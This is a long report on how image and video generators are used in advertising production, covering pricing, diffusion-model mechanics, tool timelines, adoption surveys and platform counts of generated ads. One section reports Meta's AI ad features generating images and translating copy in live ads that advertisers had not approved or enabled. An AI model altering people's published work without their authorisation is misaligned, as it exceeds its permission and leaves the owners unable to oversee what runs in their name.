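# Image and video generators in advertising and commercial production: the evidence since 2022

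## How commercial images and films are made, and what generators can do

Image and video generators are models that make or alter pictures or film from text, sketches or reference images. Advertisers have used them since 2022, when the first good ones opened to the public, for product photographs, posters, social media clips and lately whole commercials. In the trade, an asset is any finished piece of advertising material, such as a banner, a product photograph or a six-second film. An asset counts as generated when its main picture or footage comes from a model, and as AI-assisted when a model altered or extended material that people shot or drew. The distinction matters throughout this report because advertisers can truthfully claim to use AI in either case, even if they only widened the sky in a photograph.

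### One campaign, step by step

When a drinks company wants to launch a new flavour, its marketing department writes a brief stating the product, audience, budget and date. The company gives the brief to an advertising agency or to its in-house team, the employees who make its ads. Many agencies belong to large groups called holding companies, such as WPP, Omnicom and Publicis. In-house staff earn salaries, while an agency usually charges a monthly retainer or a project fee based on the hours it expects its staff to spend.

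A copywriter and an art director at the agency come up with the concept. An artist, often a freelancer on a day rate, then draws the storyboard, a sequence of sketches that shows the film shot by shot. Some advertisers run a panel test, in which a research firm shows the storyboard or the finished film to recruited viewers and predicts sales or brand effects from their responses.

Most agencies hire a production company to shoot the film. Several companies bid, each with a director and a price. Under *The Universal Principles of Engagement*, a set of contracting rules for the trade, the agency normally acts as the advertiser's agent when it hires the production company. American bidders fill in a standard form from AICP, the production companies' trade body. AICP introduced the form in 1975 to end the confusion of competing forms, according to its *Bidding Resources*. Production companies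 add a percentage, the "production fee", to their estimated costs to cover overheads and leave a profit, according to Wrapbook, which sells software to producers.

Commercials are commonly priced in one of two ways. Under a firm bid, according to guidelines from AICP (2020), the accepted proposal becomes the contract price, and the production company doesn't have to tell the client what it spent. Under cost-plus-fixed-fee, the client pays the actual costs and a fee agreed in advance. Suppose a company estimates a shoot at $200,000, adds 20 per cent and quotes $240,000, and the job then costs $150,000. On a firm bid the company keeps $90,000. On cost-plus with a $40,000 fee, it keeps $40,000 and the client pays $190,000. If a generator replaces an expensive location, the saving therefore goes to the production company under a firm bid, at least until rival bidders lower their prices, and to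 the advertiser under cost-plus. Both are paid in instalments, which AICP's *Standard Commercial Production Agreement* (2021) ties to signing, approval of the photography and delivery.

A casting director finds the performers for a fee. The performers earn a session fee for the day and, under many contracts, further payments for as long as the ad runs. A generated person can now take their place, either a synthetic performer, which does not resemble a recognisable real individual, or a digital replica, which reproduces the likeness or voice of a real, identifiable person.

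For the shoot, the production company rents a studio and hires a crew, most of them freelancers on day rates. A stills photographer typically charges a day rate plus a licence fee that depends on where and for how long the pictures will run.

In post-production, editors, colourists, sound mixers and visual-effects artists then turn the footage into a film. An independent effects house quotes for the job or bills by the day, but some agencies keep the work in-house, which the independents have long resented. SHOOT, a trade magazine, reported that their association, AICE, campaigned for advertisers to make agencies disclose in-house post-production on their estimates. The final bill for a film combines production, post-production, audio, music, agency and talent costs. AICP's online bidding system brings these together, according to LBBOnline's *AICP's Bid Management Platform aBID Ushers in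 New Era of Transparency*.

A campaign usually needs versioning, which means making many variants of one ad for different sizes, languages, audiences or places. If the drinks company launches in ten countries, with five formats and four audiences in each, it needs 200 assets. Agency studios and specialist firms do this work and commonly charge per asset or per hour.

The last step is media buying. A media agency buys the ad space for a fee or a commission on the spending, and for a large campaign the space usually costs far more than the film. On platforms such as Meta or TikTok, the agency bids in automatic auctions and pays by the click or by the impression, which is one showing of an ad to one person. The click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions. Advertisers get these figures quickly, so they can run field experiments, which test rival ads on real audiences under conditions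 the researchers control. When researchers lack that control, they look for a quasi-experiment, a comparison of naturally occurring cases that differ almost only in the thing being studied. Some ads now also carry a disclosure label, a notice that AI made or altered them.

### How a generator makes a picture

Most text-to-image models work by removing noise. Their makers start from a very large collection of pictures with captions. A program takes one picture and mixes random static into it. If p is the clean picture, n the static and a a number between 0 and 1, the spoilt picture is

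x = √a · p + √(1 − a) · n

When a = 1 the picture is intact, and when a = 0 only static remains. A neural network receives x, a and the caption, and outputs an estimate of n. The program compares this estimate with the static it added, then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the squared error. It repeats this over a very large number of pictures and levels of static.

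To make a new picture, the software starts from pure static and the user's text prompt. A neural network estimates the static, the software removes a little of it, and this repeats, typically tens of times, until a picture remains. At each step the software usually makes a second estimate without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two, so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Different starting static gives a different picture, so designers generate many and keep one. Video models process many frames together to keep them consistent, but the computation needed rises steeply with length, which is why early clips lasted only seconds. Some newer image models, including the one OpenAI built into ChatGPT in 2025, instead produce a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces words.

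The model's weights encode general patterns in how cans look, not an exact copy of the drinks company's can. The software draws the can afresh each time, and the label may be only nearly right. A label with errors is useless to an advertiser, and several techniques exist to reduce them.

The simplest method is to supply a reference image, here a photograph of the can, with the prompt. The network takes both as input. Google, for example, advertises that its Gemini app can turn up to five photos into a video.

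Fine-tuning changes the model's weights to teach it a particular product. The advertiser briefly continues the model's training on perhaps twenty or thirty photographs of the product, captioned with an invented name. Using that name in a prompt then makes the model generate that product. Someone still has to photograph the real product first, and a new label design requires new photographs and more training.

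Inpainting changes only one part of a picture. The user paints a mask over the area to be changed, such as the background behind a photographed can. In the basic method, the software restores the original pixels outside the mask at every step of generation, so that the edges of the new area match its surroundings. The result, a real photograph of the can with a generated beach behind it, is an AI-assisted asset. OpenAI's *Changelog* records a related method, dated 4 November 2026, in which the user draws marks on the picture to guide the edit.

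In image-to-video generation, the user supplies a still image and the model generates the frames that follow. This suits agencies because the client can approve the still, as it would a storyboard frame, before anyone pays for footage. Since August 2026, users of Google's Gemini Omni Flash have also been able to specify the last frame or extend an existing clip, according to Google's release log.

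### The tools since 2022

Several of the generators that introduced the trade to this technology have already gone.

- 2022: OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to the public as a beta in the middle of the year, according to Itdaily's *OpenAI retires AI image model DALL-E*. Midjourney opened its own beta in July, and in August Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone could download. OpenAI's *Deprecations* dates the removal of DALL-E 2 and 3 from its API, the channel through which other firms' software calls a model, to 12 May 2026. ChatGPT users had until 30 August to save their DALL-E pictures, Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* warned. Midjourney is still on offer; Antipov, in *Нейросети для генерации видео*, a Russian blog guide of October 2026, covers it among current video tools. Copies of Stable Diffusion keep working on their owners'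 machines.
- 2023: Adobe launched Firefly in March and soon put it into Photoshop as an inpainting tool, which brought generation into software that designers already had open. Firefly remains on sale and now also offers other companies' models, among them Gemini Omni Flash, as Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* mentions.
- 2024: OpenAI previewed Sora, its video generator, in February and released it ten months later to a mixed reception, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its powerful AI video app* recalls.
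- 2025: Google's Veo 3 arrived in May with sound. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced synchronised dialogue and effects on 30 September. Neither version survives in its makers' main channels. Google scheduled Veo 3's removal from its API for 30 June 2026 and named Veo 3.1 as the replacement. OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the last day of the API, with no replacement.
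- Late 2026: The tools in use include OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.6 and Google's Nano Banana 2.1 for stills, and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, ByteDance's Seedance, Kling and Runway for video. Some come inside advertising products. TikTok's Symphony ad tools received the latest Seedance model in November, Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok updates its AI video ad tools*, reported.

OpenAI ended Sora because it wanted the computing power and staff for enterprise products, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), so picture quality does not explain the decision. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* described a plan to bring it back. The model would go to a start-up co-founded by the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research head, Bill Peebles, which would sell it as a professional film tool. The two sides had not settled terms, according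 to 杨's *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (2026).

The short lives of image and video models are a practical problem for agencies. In November, OpenAI announced that it will shut down gpt-image-2 on 10 February 2027, less than ten months after releasing it in April 2026. Google gave fifteen days' notice of Veo 3's shutdown. An agency that has developed a campaign's look with one model must recreate it with the next, often while the campaign is running. Agencies can avoid this by using models with downloadable weights, but they must then run the models themselves.

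### Faults that cost advertisers money

The most obvious faults of video generators were short clips and a lack of sound, and developers have fixed both for short ads. Sound is now a baseline expectation and standard clips run 15 to 30 seconds, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). On 5 November, Google raised its clip limit from 10 seconds to 15 and cut the price by 30 per cent (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). A 15-second social ad can therefore be a single clip. A longer commercial needs several clips, but human directors also cut between shots, so the product and the actor mainly need to look the same after each cut.

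The evidence on that is weaker. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) quotes Google's promise of "less visual drift or morphing" between shots, which suggests that some remains. Google also claims that Nano Banana 2.1, released in October, is significantly better at lettering and at keeping a character the same over successive edits. WPP has tested Omni Flash for "precise product swaps" and for adapting ads to local markets, but the source is a testimonial on Google Cloud's site. These accounts come from sellers and give no failure rates. Developers seem to have reduced changing faces, distorted products and wrong logos without eliminating them, so somebody still has to check every asset. Designers can fix logos the old way, by laying the real one over the picture in post-production.

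Independent rankings measure which clips viewers prefer, so they don't establish whether a generator can show a product accurately. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, shows people two clips without naming the models, asks which they prefer, and converts the votes into Elo scores, as used in chess. In one 2026 snapshot of its *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, Seedance 2.0 scored 1,211 and Veo 3.1 scored 1,094. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Seedance would win about two comparisons in three. But voters who have never seen a drinks company's can cannot tell whether its label is wrong in the clip.

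The same leaderboard lists Veo 3.1 at $24 a minute. Thirty seconds of footage would cost $12, or $240 if the team kept one clip in twenty. That is very little compared with the price of a shoot, and most of the remaining cost is paying people to choose, check and repair clips.

General-purpose models can avoid the redrawing problem by writing code or operating 3D software. *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (深眸财经, 2026), a Chinese business column, describes people using Claude Opus 5.5 to write code that animates and assembles a promotional video, in one case for about $2. GPT-6 Astra can operate 3D software such as Blender. The user can change a shot by editing a few lines of code, and the colours and lettering come out exactly as specified. According to the column, the method's strength is in motion graphics and explainers rather than realism.

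### Four meanings of adoption

People who report that the industry has adopted these tools may mean any of four things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. A person uses the tool. Surveys of staff measure this, and the bar is often low: an art director who tried Midjourney once for a mood board may count.
2. A firm uses it. One enthusiastic department can make a company of 10,000 an adopter, so large firms score high almost automatically.
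3. A share of assets comes from it. This requires somebody to count ads and to decide which are generated and which AI-assisted.
4. Costs or staffing change because of it. Only budgets, fees and employment records can show this, and only against some estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

Diffusion, the spread of a technology through its possible users, can be nearly complete in the first sense and almost absent in the fourth, as in an agency where everybody sketches ideas with a generator but shoots every film as before. The third sense can mislead. If the drinks company shoots one film and generates 400 banners, more than 99 per cent of its assets are generated, but most of its production budget may still have gone on the film. Counting by impressions or by spending would give different figures.

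Compilations such as Santos's *AI Video Editing Statistics* (2026) list adoption surveys, official business data and figures on editors' jobs together, although these belong under different headings. A single claim can also fall under more than one heading. *Runway Ads Is Generally Available* (gen-ai.news, 2026) gives Runway's report that its own marketing team, using a product that makes variants of successful ads, raised its weekly volume of ads tenfold and cut the cost of winning each subscriber by 41 per cent. The first figure describes output but does not give a share. The second seems to fit the fourth meaning, but the cost of winning a subscriber depends on media prices and on how well the ads sell, so it could fall by 41 per cent without any change in what the ads cost to make or how many people made them.

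## What advertisers and agencies say in surveys

Most published figures on adoption come from surveys by trade bodies, research firms and companies that sell advertising software. Respondents usually report whether they or their employers use generative AI, which includes chatbots as well as image and video generators. One American survey series also reports the share of ads that involve generative AI.

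### The IAB's video surveys

The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB) is an American trade body for online advertising with more than 700 member companies. Each year the research firm Advertiser Perceptions surveys buyers of digital video ads for the IAB, covering ads on streaming television, social platforms and websites. Respondents complete a 15-minute anonymous online questionnaire. To qualify, they must have a say in digital video spending, work for an agency or an advertiser, and have spent at least $1 million on advertising in the previous year. IAB's *2025 Digital Video Ad Spend & Strategy Report* (2025) draws on 368 responses collected between 17 February and 7 March 2025. Its *2026 Digital Video Ad Spend & Strategy Report* (2026) draws on 360 collected between 20 February and 13 March 2026. In both years 65 per cent of respondents came from companies with media spending of $50 million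 or more, so the results mostly describe large buyers.

In the 2025 survey, half of the buyers already used generative AI to make video ads and another 34 per cent planned to (Cross-Kovoor, 2025, *Half of US Buyers are Using Generative AI*). They had built or enhanced 22 per cent of their video ads with it in 2024 (EMARKETER, *Nearly 40% of video ads will use genAI by 2026, says IAB*). They expected the share to reach around 30 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026 (Marketing Brew, 2025, *GenAI is officially coming for digital video ad creation*).

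In July 2026, IAB reported in *Business Outcomes Are Just the Beginning* that nearly two in three buyers now used generative AI for video ads. They expected to use it in one third of their ad assets that year and in 43 per cent by 2027. IAB now put the 2025 share at "one-fourth".

| Year in which the ads ran | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 22% | no figure |
| 2025 | about 30% (forecast) | about 25% |
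| 2026 | 39% (forecast) | about 33% (forecast) |
| 2027 | no figure | 43% (forecast) |

The two figures for 2025 probably differ because the higher one was a forecast. Buyers gave it in February and March 2025, while the lower figure came from buyers who answered in 2026, after the year had ended. The IAB's release gives no reason for the change, but the estimate for 2026 also fell, from 39 per cent to a third. For both years, the earlier group's figure was five or six points higher than the later group's.

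The wording also changed. In Marketing Dive's summary, the 2025 share covered video ads "built from scratch or enhanced" with generative AI. In 2026 IAB wrote of "ad assets" that "will leverage GenAI", which is at least as broad. If buyers counted every version of an ad as an asset, the new wording should have raised the share, because versioning is one of their main uses of AI, so it doesn't easily explain a fall. Chance could account for some of the fall. If individual answers typically lie 30 points from the average, two samples of about 360 people will typically differ by about two points.

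The fairest comparison is between buyers' figures for completed years, which were 22 per cent for 2024 and about 25 per cent for 2025. Buyers had forecast a rise of eight points between those years, but the actual rise seems to have been about three. They now forecast another eight-point rise for 2026. If they are over-optimistic by the same proportion, the 2026 figure will be about 28 per cent.

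IAB also doesn't make clear whose ads these are. Its 2026 release reports that nearly two in three buyers use generative AI, and the next sentence gives the share of "their ad assets". If "their" refers to all buyers, those who use the technology must use it in about half of their assets, because the others use it in none. If it refers only to the users, the average across all buyers is about 22 per cent. IAB also doesn't mention weighting the answers by number of ads when it describes its method, so a company that ran ten video ads may count for as much as one that ran a thousand.

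### Whether small advertisers lead or lag

Smaller advertisers appeared to be ahead in using generative AI for video ads in 2025. Cross-Kovoor reported that those spending less than $10 million a year expected to use it in 33 per cent of their video ads, compared with 32 per cent for mid-sized advertisers and 28 per cent for large ones. For 2026 the three groups expected 45, 42 and 36 per cent respectively, according to Marketing Dive. Cost probably explains the difference, since a company that can't afford a film crew gains more from a generator than one that can.

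A year later IAB described smaller buyers as "slower to adapt" and reported that 96 per cent of them were not satisfied with their current level of generative AI use in making ads. Most of them presumably want to use it more, since more than four in ten wanted better proof that the ads perform and easier connections to the platforms and to ad-buying software. Some could be dissatisfied because they want to use it less.

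The evidence for this reversal is thin. Buyers who spent less than $10 million made up 15 per cent of the 2025 sample, about 55 people, and 16 per cent of the 2026 sample, about 58 people. With groups this small, the gap between 33 and 28 per cent in 2025 could easily be due to chance. The first part of IAB's 2026 report also grouped together all buyers spending less than $50 million, so the "smaller" buyers of the two years may not be the same kind of company. IAB's July release does not break down the share of assets by buyer size.

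Another survey by the same research firm, Advertiser Perceptions' *AI and Ad Creative* (2026), points the other way. In January 2026, among advertisers that used AI in their creative work, 33 per cent of those spending between $1 million and $25 million used it for all their assets, compared with 15 per cent of those spending more. Both results could be true if some small advertisers rely on generators almost completely while a larger group has barely started using them, but neither survey tests this. Both surveys also exclude advertisers with budgets under $1 million, such as a café or plumber spending a few thousand dollars a year on Facebook ads.

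### British advertisers

ISBA, the trade body for British advertisers, has the earliest baseline among these surveys. Its *Marketers’ adoption of Gen AI is ramping up* reports that the share of advertisers with at least one live use of generative AI rose from 9 per cent in April 2024 to 41 per cent by July 2025.

In July 2026 ISBA published a survey with 200 responses, mostly from people in marketing, media and procurement. *Major survey reveals impact of Gen AI on Effective Advertising* (2026) reports that 99 per cent of advertisers were engaging with generative AI. But only 65 per cent of individuals used it regularly, 28 per cent thought it had a meaningful effect on their daily work, and 14 per cent of advertisers reported a significant effect on business results.

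Companies can count as "engaging" with generative AI without using it widely. *GenAI is Reshaping Agency Relationships Finds UK Advertiser Survey* (Meier, 2026) reports that 57 per cent of respondents described their companies as exploring or experimenting, 20 per cent as launching and 18 per cent as scaling up. The share scaling up was the same as in 2025, although the tools improved a great deal over the year. The published figures also don't separate advertising work from office work, so a marketer who drafts emails with a chatbot every day may well count as a regular user. ISBA (2026) restricts the full report to its members, so outsiders can't check the questions.

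Meier reports that the main aim of the AI strategy was to save time and money for 76 per cent of respondents and to make marketing more effective for 24 per cent. Among those who put effectiveness first, 25 per cent reported a significant or transformational effect on the business, against 11 per cent of the others. ISBA suggests that the greatest returns go to companies that concentrate on effectiveness. That is plausible, but in a sample of 200 these percentages represent about 12 of 48 companies and 17 of 152. The cause could also run the other way, because a marketing director who has seen sales rise is more likely to describe the aim as effectiveness than one who has only seen costs fall.

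Meier reports that 63 per cent of respondents had seen some or significant change in their agency relationships for content production over the previous 12 months, compared with 49 per cent for creative agencies and 42 per cent for media agencies. When ISBA asked what held back the tools already in use, the most common answer was creative quality (20 per cent), followed by governance (17 per cent), and measurement and skills (15 per cent each).

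### American agencies

In surveys, agencies report earlier adoption of generative AI than advertisers do. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, surveys agencies jointly with the 4As, the American agencies' trade association. More than 60 per cent of agencies used generative AI in 2024 and another 31 per cent were exploring it, according to Forrester's *US Agencies Are Currently Leading Generative AI Adoption*. Marketing Dive reported that 69 per cent of respondents at creative agencies in that survey used it, compared with 57 per cent at media agencies.

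By 2026, 87 per cent of US marketing agencies used AI, according to EMARKETER's *Agencies adopt AI en masse, but creativity concerns persist*. Forrester's *Nine In 10 US Marketing Agencies Use AI To Cut Costs* (2026) rounds this to nine in ten. Nearly 200 agency decision-makers at vice-president level or above answered the survey in April, according to MediaPost's *4As, Forrester* (2026). Nearly all the agencies that were exploring AI in 2024 therefore seem to have started using it. Half of agencies also used agentic AI, software that carries out several steps of a task by itself, to run campaigns.

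An agency could be among the 87 per cent without ever having made an image with AI. The highest figures that Forrester published for particular tasks are 74 per cent for summarising documents and communications and 70 per cent for research on markets and competitors. The release lists creative content among the most common uses but gives no percentage for it.

The agencies' reservations were mostly about risk, with 63 per cent worried about accuracy and bias, 62 per cent about legal problems, and 55 per cent about privacy and security. The main obstacles to agentic AI were a lack of expertise (54 per cent) and inadequate data systems (51 per cent). Forrester argues that agencies have concentrated on efficiency at the expense of creativity, while most still treat AI as a cost of doing business. It may be right, but the published survey figures cover what agencies use and worry about, and don't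 measure whether the work has become less creative.

### Which tasks people use it for

Advertiser Perceptions gives the clearest breakdown and publishes its questions. It interviewed 303 people online between 2 and 12 January 2026, 60 per cent of them at agencies and 40 per cent at advertisers. They chose the statement that best described their company's, or their main clients', "current and future use of AI in generating creative assets". Sixty-three per cent already used AI, 28 per cent planned to, and 9 per cent had no plans to. The firm then asked the 190 users how they used it. The last column converts their answers into shares of the whole sample.

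| Use of AI | Share of users | Share of all 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing assets, such as refining photos or audio | 74% | 46% |
| Adjusting assets to each platform's specifications | 63% | 40% |
| Personalising assets | 57% | 36% |
| Strategy and ideas | 50% | 31% |
| Generating an entire asset | 38% | 24% |

About two thirds of respondents used AI, but only about a quarter used it to make a whole asset. Even that quarter is a generous figure for image and video generation, because the survey counts text as a creative asset, so a respondent who generated one complete headline could truthfully tick the last line of the table. Of the users, 72 per cent applied AI to copywriting, and the same share applied it to still images and to video. Only 24 per cent of users, or 15 per cent of the whole sample, used AI for all their assets.

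XR, which sells software and services for producing and delivering ads, surveyed more than 400 advertising professionals in the United States and Britain for *88% of US advertisers now use AI in creative production* (2026). It found that 88 per cent were using or piloting AI in production and nearly half used it daily. The most common use was visual effects and compositing (combining several pictures into one shot), at 45 per cent, followed by performance analysis and creative testing (44 per cent), image creation (44 per cent), video and motion generation (42 per cent), scripts and copy (41 per cent) and versioning (38 per cent).

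In XR's ranking, as in the January survey, the most common task is work on existing material. XR's image and video figures look higher than the 24 per cent who generated entire assets in January. Growth over the eight months between the surveys may explain some of the difference, but a generated storyboard frame that customers never see would also count as image creation. XR describes production companies as "furthest along" because 79 per cent of them use or pilot AI, but the figure for all respondents is higher, at 88 per cent. The two numbers must measure different things, and XR doesn't explain how, so its overall percentages also deserve caution.

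### Why the percentages vary so much

Adoption figures for 2026 vary widely. Mediaocean, another seller of advertising software, reported in its 2026 outlook that 33 per cent of marketers used AI for creative development, compared with the 88 per cent that XR reported. Much of the difference probably comes from what the surveys asked. XR counted pilots and any task in production, including scripts and ad testing, whereas Mediaocean reported creative development separately from data analysis and market research, which each reached 43 per cent.

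IAB's phrase "built or enhanced" combines generated and AI-assisted ads in one figure. If a carmaker shoots a film and uses AI to crop it into nine shapes for social platforms, all nine assets count, as does a film made entirely with a generator. Among the IAB's 2025 respondents who used or planned to use generative AI for multiple versions of ads, making versions for different audiences was the most common purpose, at 42 per cent. The one third for 2026 must therefore include many AI-assisted assets, and there is no way to work out how many are generated.

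The respondents are not a random sample of the industry. ISBA surveys advertisers, many of them its own members, and XR has a product to sell to the people it surveys. Advertiser Perceptions recruits from its own panel and from partners. The IAB's video board in 2025 included Meta, Google, Amazon Ads and TikTok, which sell advertising space and offer advertisers tools to generate ads, though it also included advertisers such as Coca-Cola and Unilever. None of this shows that anybody altered a figure. The bias is more likely to come from who responds, because people interested in AI are more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it.

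Some samples are also tiny. IAB Europe, a sister body, found that 86 per cent of organisations used AI for marketing, but Rijo (2026) pointed out in *IAB Europe finds 86% use AI for marketing* that the survey had only 50 respondents. Even if those 50 had been a random sample, the margin of error would be about ten points either way. They rated the current performance of AI in their advertising operations at 2.76 out of 5, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Adoption Was the Easy Part*, so high adoption doesn't necessarily mean that users are satisfied.

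Respondents also have reason to look modern. In *Making the Agentic Marketing Transformation a Reality*, by the consultancy BCG, 96 per cent of chief marketing officers surveyed reported a significant end-to-end transformation of their departments through AI. In the same research, 42 per cent said they still used generative AI only as an assistant for individual tasks in a handful of workflows. If the same people answered both questions, at least 38 per cent gave both answers. BCG allows that both statements can be true, but it evidently didn't trust the executives' own descriptions, because it sorted them by how they deployed AI and ignored their stated ambition, budget and self-reported sophistication.

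Surveys can also underestimate AI use. More than half of the IAB's 2026 respondents were vice-presidents or above, and people at that level approve ads but don't make them. A media buyer may not know that a freelance retoucher generated the sky in a car ad, and would then leave that ad out of the estimate. Among AI users in the Advertiser Perceptions survey, only 33 per cent always disclosed their use of it, while 53 per cent sometimes did and 11 per cent never did. Studies that try to detect generated pictures in live ads don't depend on respondents' memory or honesty, but the detectors also make mistakes.

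## Counts of generated ads on advertising platforms

Some advertising platforms supply generators and log what advertisers make with them, so they can count generated ads without a survey. Academics have analysed one platform's logs from 2023, and Meta tells investors how many advertisers use its tools. Ads made with outside tools don't appear in such logs. To find those, the company Resemble AI collected live ads in September 2026 and ran detection software on them.

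### What the advertiser supplies and who approves the result

Taboola, which places ads on news sites such as MSN and USA Today, offers advertisers its GenAI Ad Maker while they set up a campaign. They can still upload a picture and caption, or they can type a description of the ad. The 2023 version used Stable Diffusion 2 to make several pictures from the description and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write captions, and the advertiser chose which to run, according to *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025). The tool is free.

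Meta's Advantage+ creative tools mostly start from material the advertiser already has. AdExchanger reported that in 2024 they could extend a photograph beyond its edges, generate a new background or write text. By July 2026 they could also make still images from an advertiser's videos, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Meta wants advertisers to generate many variations of an ad and find out which works best, as *Meta outlines best practices for AI-generated multimedia ads* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes.

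On Meta, an altered ad can run before the advertiser has seen it. Bookshop.org, an online bookseller, found an illustration in one of its ads that nobody at the company had made. An account update had opted the company into a generative feature, according to *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026). The bookseller then turned off all of Meta's AI ad features. Exverus, a digital agency, complained that Meta had translated copy and generated images from brands' photographs, sometimes in campaigns where nobody had enabled the features. The agency had to pull live ads to remove the changes.

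Meta's new commercial terms took effect on 30 October 2026. The trade magazine Adweek, which saw a preview, read them as making advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever Meta's AI creates or changes, including through features that Meta switches on itself. Under the earlier wording quoted by Adweek, advertisers were responsible for the output only if they had chosen to use the tools. Rijo couldn't open the preview to check the passages.

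Advertisers on the other large platforms start from different material. Google's automated campaigns take a web address and a short description, and suggest headlines and images for the advertiser to keep or reject. On Amazon, a seller picks one of its listed products and receives a short video or pictures of the product in a setting such as a kitchen. TikTok's Symphony turns a product page or photographs into short videos, which an on-screen avatar can present. Amazon's 2026 advertising conference also included demonstrations of AI that helps advertisers turn business objectives into results, according to Forrester's *Advertising* blog.

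Since July 2026, Google has also automatically labelled generated ads that it detects through SynthID, its invisible watermark (Hutchinson 2026, *Google adds AI creation disclosure for ads*). This method should produce very few false alarms, but it detects only pictures from generators that insert the watermark.

### What the platforms' own figures show

Exner and colleagues obtained Taboola's records of all 305,121 English-language ads active from 3 June to 15 August 2023, which 7,074 advertisers had placed. Taboola released the Ad Maker to all its English-language advertisers on 12 July. By 15 August, 6.25 per cent of advertisers, or roughly 440, had used it at least once. The tool produced 3.04 per cent of the images and 2.43 per cent of the captions in ads after the launch. If its users ran as many ads on average as other advertisers, about half of their images came from it. On average,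 the generated images drew about as many clicks as the others.

These rates come from logs rather than guesses about which pictures are generated, but they include only output that advertisers used exactly as the tool supplied it. If an advertiser retouched a generated picture, or made one in Midjourney and uploaded it, the researchers counted it as human-made. Taboola's staff and advertisers told them that uploading was rare because the built-in tool was easier. That was plausible in the summer of 2023, but it would be a poor assumption now that many designers have a generator in Photoshop.

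Meta has given figures for advertisers:

| Date | Users of at least one of Meta's generative ad tools |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | More than 1 million advertisers in the past month |
| First quarter of 2026 | 8 million |
| July 2026 | More than 9 million small businesses |
| October 2026 | Nearly 10 million advertisers |

The figure had doubled from 4 million to 8 million within months, according to PPC Land, so growth has slowed since. The October figure comes from *Meta's ad revenue gains 26%* (Rijo, 2026). The rows are not strictly comparable, because Meta changed how it described the users and the first row covers a single month.

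Meta's count of ten million advertisers would include any that tried a single tool once. If Meta also counts advertisers for whom it switched a feature on, it would have counted Bookshop.org before the company knew about the feature. The figure measures adoption by firms, as defined at the start of this report, and not the number of ads generated.

Meta has also given growth rates without the underlying counts. Advertisers' adoption of image generation more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026. Marketing Dive reported that 20 per cent more advertisers used at least one of Meta's video generators in the third quarter of 2025 than in the quarter before.

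Meta's revenue from its Advantage+ "end-to-end solutions" doesn't measure how much advertisers use generated ads, because these products also automate targeting, placement and budgets. In July 2026 that revenue was running at more than $75 billion a year. This was nearly a third of Meta's ad revenue, which was $59.4 billion for the quarter, or about $238 billion a year. Meta's example on the call was an Indian clothing brand, Underneat, that used Advantage+ for targeting, placement and budgets, and Meta didn't mention any generated pictures.

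### The plan to automate ads completely

In 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that over the long term advertisers would give Meta "a business objective and a budget" and Meta would do the rest, AdExchanger reported. He repeated this aim to investors in late 2025, when Marketing Dive described a system that would handle everything from making assets to targeting. According to press reports that year, Meta aimed to fully automate ad creation by the end of 2026.

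With less than a month to go, Meta looks certain to miss that date. On 7 July 2026 it launched Muse Image, the image model that Zuckerberg expected to "supercharge" its ad tools, and said advertisers would get it in Advantage+ creative within weeks. *Brainlabs warns Meta's AI creative could leave brands unsure what worked* (Rijo, 2026) cites a column from the agency Brainlabs, according to which the model had still not arrived there on 9 November. Meta's July description of the tools also assumed that advertisers would supply existing pictures or video. Meta has automated more of the editing of finished ads, which is what Bookshop.org and Exverus objected to.

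Some advertisers may not want Meta to keep changing their ads without an approval process or a detailed record of the changes. Liz DeAngelis, the Brainlabs executive who wrote the column, would test Muse Image but wouldn't give it a whole campaign on the first day. She worries that under those conditions an advertiser could see better results and never learn which picture or message caused them. Continual changes would also make generated ads harder to count. Meta's developer page for Muse Image lists personalisation for each user among its purposes, and if every viewer gets a different picture, there is no fixed set of ads to sample.

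### Resemble AI's scan of Meta's Ad Library

Resemble AI sells software that detects synthetic media. In September 2026 it searched Meta's Ad Library, a public archive of Facebook and Instagram ads, for the names of 509 companies in 26 industries, including Temu, Wayfair and Lufthansa. It ran the images and videos through its own detector and counted those labelled "Fake" as AI. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company flagged 3,379 of 37,768 files, or 8.9 per cent. The "Fake" label covers manipulated files as well as wholly generated ones.

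A search for a brand's name also finds ads by retailers, affiliates and creators, and by scammers who use the name to attract victims. Resemble sorted the files by who had run them and found that about three quarters, 28,463 files, came from the brands' own pages. For 120 of the 509 companies, no files came from their own pages. The 8.9 per cent is therefore the rate among ads that turn up in a search for well-known names, and it mostly excludes the millions of small businesses that use Meta's tools. Each file also counts once, regardless of how many people saw it.

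The September scan is also biased toward long-running ads, because Meta removes American commercial ads from its public library once they stop running. If advertisers use generators mainly for quick variants that they drop after a few days, the scan will have missed many of them.

Resemble didn't check the sound in its main collection. It checked both pictures and sound in a separate set of ads from nine betting, prediction-market and cryptocurrency brands, where audio alone caught 62 of the 142 fakes. Resemble concludes that "Every rate is a floor". Missed audio does lower the rate, but a detector that wrongly flags real photographs raises it, so 8.9 per cent could also be too high. The missing audio checks matter less for counting generated pictures, because a filmed commercial with a synthetic voice-over is at most AI-assisted.

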